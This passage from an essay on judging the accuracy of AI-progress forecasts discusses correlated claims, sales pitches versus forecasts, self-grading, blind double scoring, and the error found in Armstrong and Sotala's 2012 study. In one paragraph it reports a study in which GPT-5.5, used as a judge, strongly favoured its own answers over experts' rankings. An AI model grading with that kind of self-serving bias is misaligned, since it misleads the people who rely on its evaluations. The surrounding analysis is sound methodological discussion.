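If every pair of n claims has the same correlation r, the claims provide as much information about the average success rate as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent claims would. Fourteen claims are therefore equivalent to about four independent ones if the correlation is 0.2, and about two if it is 0.5. Nobody knows the true correlation, but it is unlikely to be zero. Schmidt, for example, based his forecast about programmers partly on figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it wasn't independent of what those companies believed. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review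 for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that AI companies and forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

With fewer claims, the less accurate side is more likely to win by luck. Suppose one side is right 70% of the time and the other 50%. If each makes fourteen independent claims, the more accurate side wins about 82% of the time. With three claims each, it wins only 54% of the time, ties 28% of the time and loses the rest.

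But merging claims can go too far. Amodei's claim about PhD-level work and Radical Ventures' claim about web agents both required capable agents, but only one came true on the narrow reading. Treating them as one claim would hide the difference between doing a task once and doing it well enough for the public to rely on. It is fairest to report the result both before and after merging.

### Does a sales pitch count as a forecast?

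Executives have products to sell and money to raise, so they gain from predicting rapid progress. Critics sell books and newsletters, and some want to change people's expectations as well as describe the future. Brooks (2020), in *predictions scorecard 2020 january 01*, wrote that he intended his dated predictions to "slow down those expectations" and counter what he saw as irrational exuberance.

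Customers, investors and workers make decisions based on sales pitches, even if an optimist might object that nobody takes them literally, and they need to know how often those pitches come true. A statement in a pitch or a critic's headline should therefore count towards accuracy if it names an event and a time and the speaker presents it as something that will happen. If the speaker presents it only as a goal, the score table should label it as one, as it does for Benioff's billion agents.

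Ten of the fourteen claims came from executives whose companies build or sell AI, and excluding these as sales pitches would lower the optimists' score. Nine of the ten have a verdict on the narrow reading, and six of those came true on time. Of the other four claims, only Chen's did. Executives know what their companies are about to release and can sometimes make a prediction come true themselves, as Benioff did with hiring. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes a similar point about AGI forecasts, saying that company leaders are selected for optimism and want to promote their work, but that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even if they were too optimistic.

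The equivalent rule for skeptics would exclude anyone with a newsletter or book to promote. That would remove Marcus's correct predictions along with Zitron's wrong ones, leaving too few claims with dates for a useful comparison.

Motives matter more for calibration than for accuracy. When Weil said "no question", he may have been reassuring customers rather than giving his own estimate. The same doubt applies to a columnist who calls a company's forecast absurd. Their claims can be scored for accuracy, but it is hard to know how confident they really were.

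### Who should judge?

Forecasters on both sides grade themselves, as Marcus, Lifland and Kokotajlo have done. Kurzweil's 86% shows how generous a self-graded score can be, and *Assessing Kurzweil* concluded that he was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". For *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, volunteers received 105 statements in random order. They judged only 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

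A few lenient grades can be enough to change a comparison. Three of the hits in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, which lists every past verdict, look doubtful:

- One forecast said that small image-recognition models would match the best score with a tenth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The evidence was a model that fell slightly short of the score with about a fifth of the parameters.
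- Another said that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of a major American chart or Spotify's top hits of 2024. The evidence was a song that had supposedly done so already and another that reached number 27 in Germany.
- The third said that a large AI company would buy or build a business making chips for running AI models. The evidence was that Altman was reportedly raising money and that large technology firms were designing chips. A note adds that the 2024 edition had broadened the wording to include "builds", although the State of AI Report claims never to edit a forecast after publication.

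The grades on all three claims are debatable. If a stricter judge marked them all as misses, the writers' score would fall to 36.5 out of 69 and the no-change rule's would rise to 36.5, eliminating the writers' lead.

Taylor and Radical Ventures both judged claims of their own to be wrong, so self-graders are not always lenient. Still, it is safer to have someone else decide the outcomes, as Cotra did when she scored her forecasts in Planned Obsolescence against the AI Digest organisers' results.

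People can still dispute an outside judge's marks, as Marcus did with Habryka's. Language models, which Goldblatt used to score Marcus's claims, also disagree with one another. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, Taylor-Watt asked three chatbots to grade a prediction about AI images, and ChatGPT gave it 7 out of 10, Claude 8 and Gemini 9.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared a language model judge with human raters. Both scored the reasoning behind forecasts of 170 events, and the humans did not see the model's scores. On a five-point scale, their scores differed by 0.42 on average. That is fairly close, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were only 0.15 apart in the study, so errors that consistently favoured one of them could reverse their order.

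*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found this kind of bias. Language models judged answers to medical questions and generally agreed with clinical experts on which AI tool was best. But GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, and its rankings of the tools had a correlation of −0.2 with the experts' rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Pooling the verdicts of several models did not solve the problem, as the correlation was still about −0.07. Judging medical answers is different from judging predictions, but a model asked whether language models have improved could well have a similar bias.

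The best method would be blind double scoring. One person collects the claims by a fixed rule, removes the speakers' names and gathers the evidence. Two others, ideally an optimist and a skeptic, then score every claim independently and in random order, checking each against its opposite as Habryka did. They publish both sets of verdicts before discussing them. Removing the names won't always hide who made a claim, because many readers will recognise a phrase like "90% of the code", but it should help with less famous claims.

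The judges should also report how much more often they agree than they would by chance. Suppose each marks 70 of 100 claims as true and they agree on 80. Two people who marked 70% true at random would agree on about 58. The judges agreed on 22 more, out of a possible 42, which gives a score of about 0.52 on a measure called Cohen's kappa. A side's lead is more credible if it holds under both judges, but if the leader changes with the judge, we can't tell from these claims which side was more accurate.

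### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) shows why a second check is worthwhile. In it, Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities. Armstrong alone reduced each prediction to a single date, usually taking the midpoint if the speaker gave a range. They concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like 15 earlier predictions that had already failed. In all three groups, many people expected human-level AI in about 15 to 25 years.

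Four years later, Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Brooks, Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups, because they had made several predictions and justified them in different ways. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

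When Armstrong sorted the predictions by profession, 54% of people working on AGI expected it in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, though they may also know more about it. The comparison with failed predictions also has a selection problem. The failed group leaves out forecasts with distant dates, because a prediction can't fail until its date has passed.

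Sarma and colleagues repeated the original result in 2026, ten years after the correction. Language models wrote most of the first draft of their review, and people then revised and fact-checked it. The mistake doesn't affect their main argument that nobody can yet measure calibration on AGI. No forecast of AGI's arrival had resolved "yes" by then, and people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may not be on long, vague ones. It is also unclear whether knowledge of AI or skill in forecasting matters more.

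The lack of an agreed definition of AGI makes this harder. One of the State of AI Report's nine forecasts for 2027 is just "AGI 2027", with no test for whether it has come true. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right. People who forecast benchmark scores find out within a year, but people who predict AGI may wait decades.
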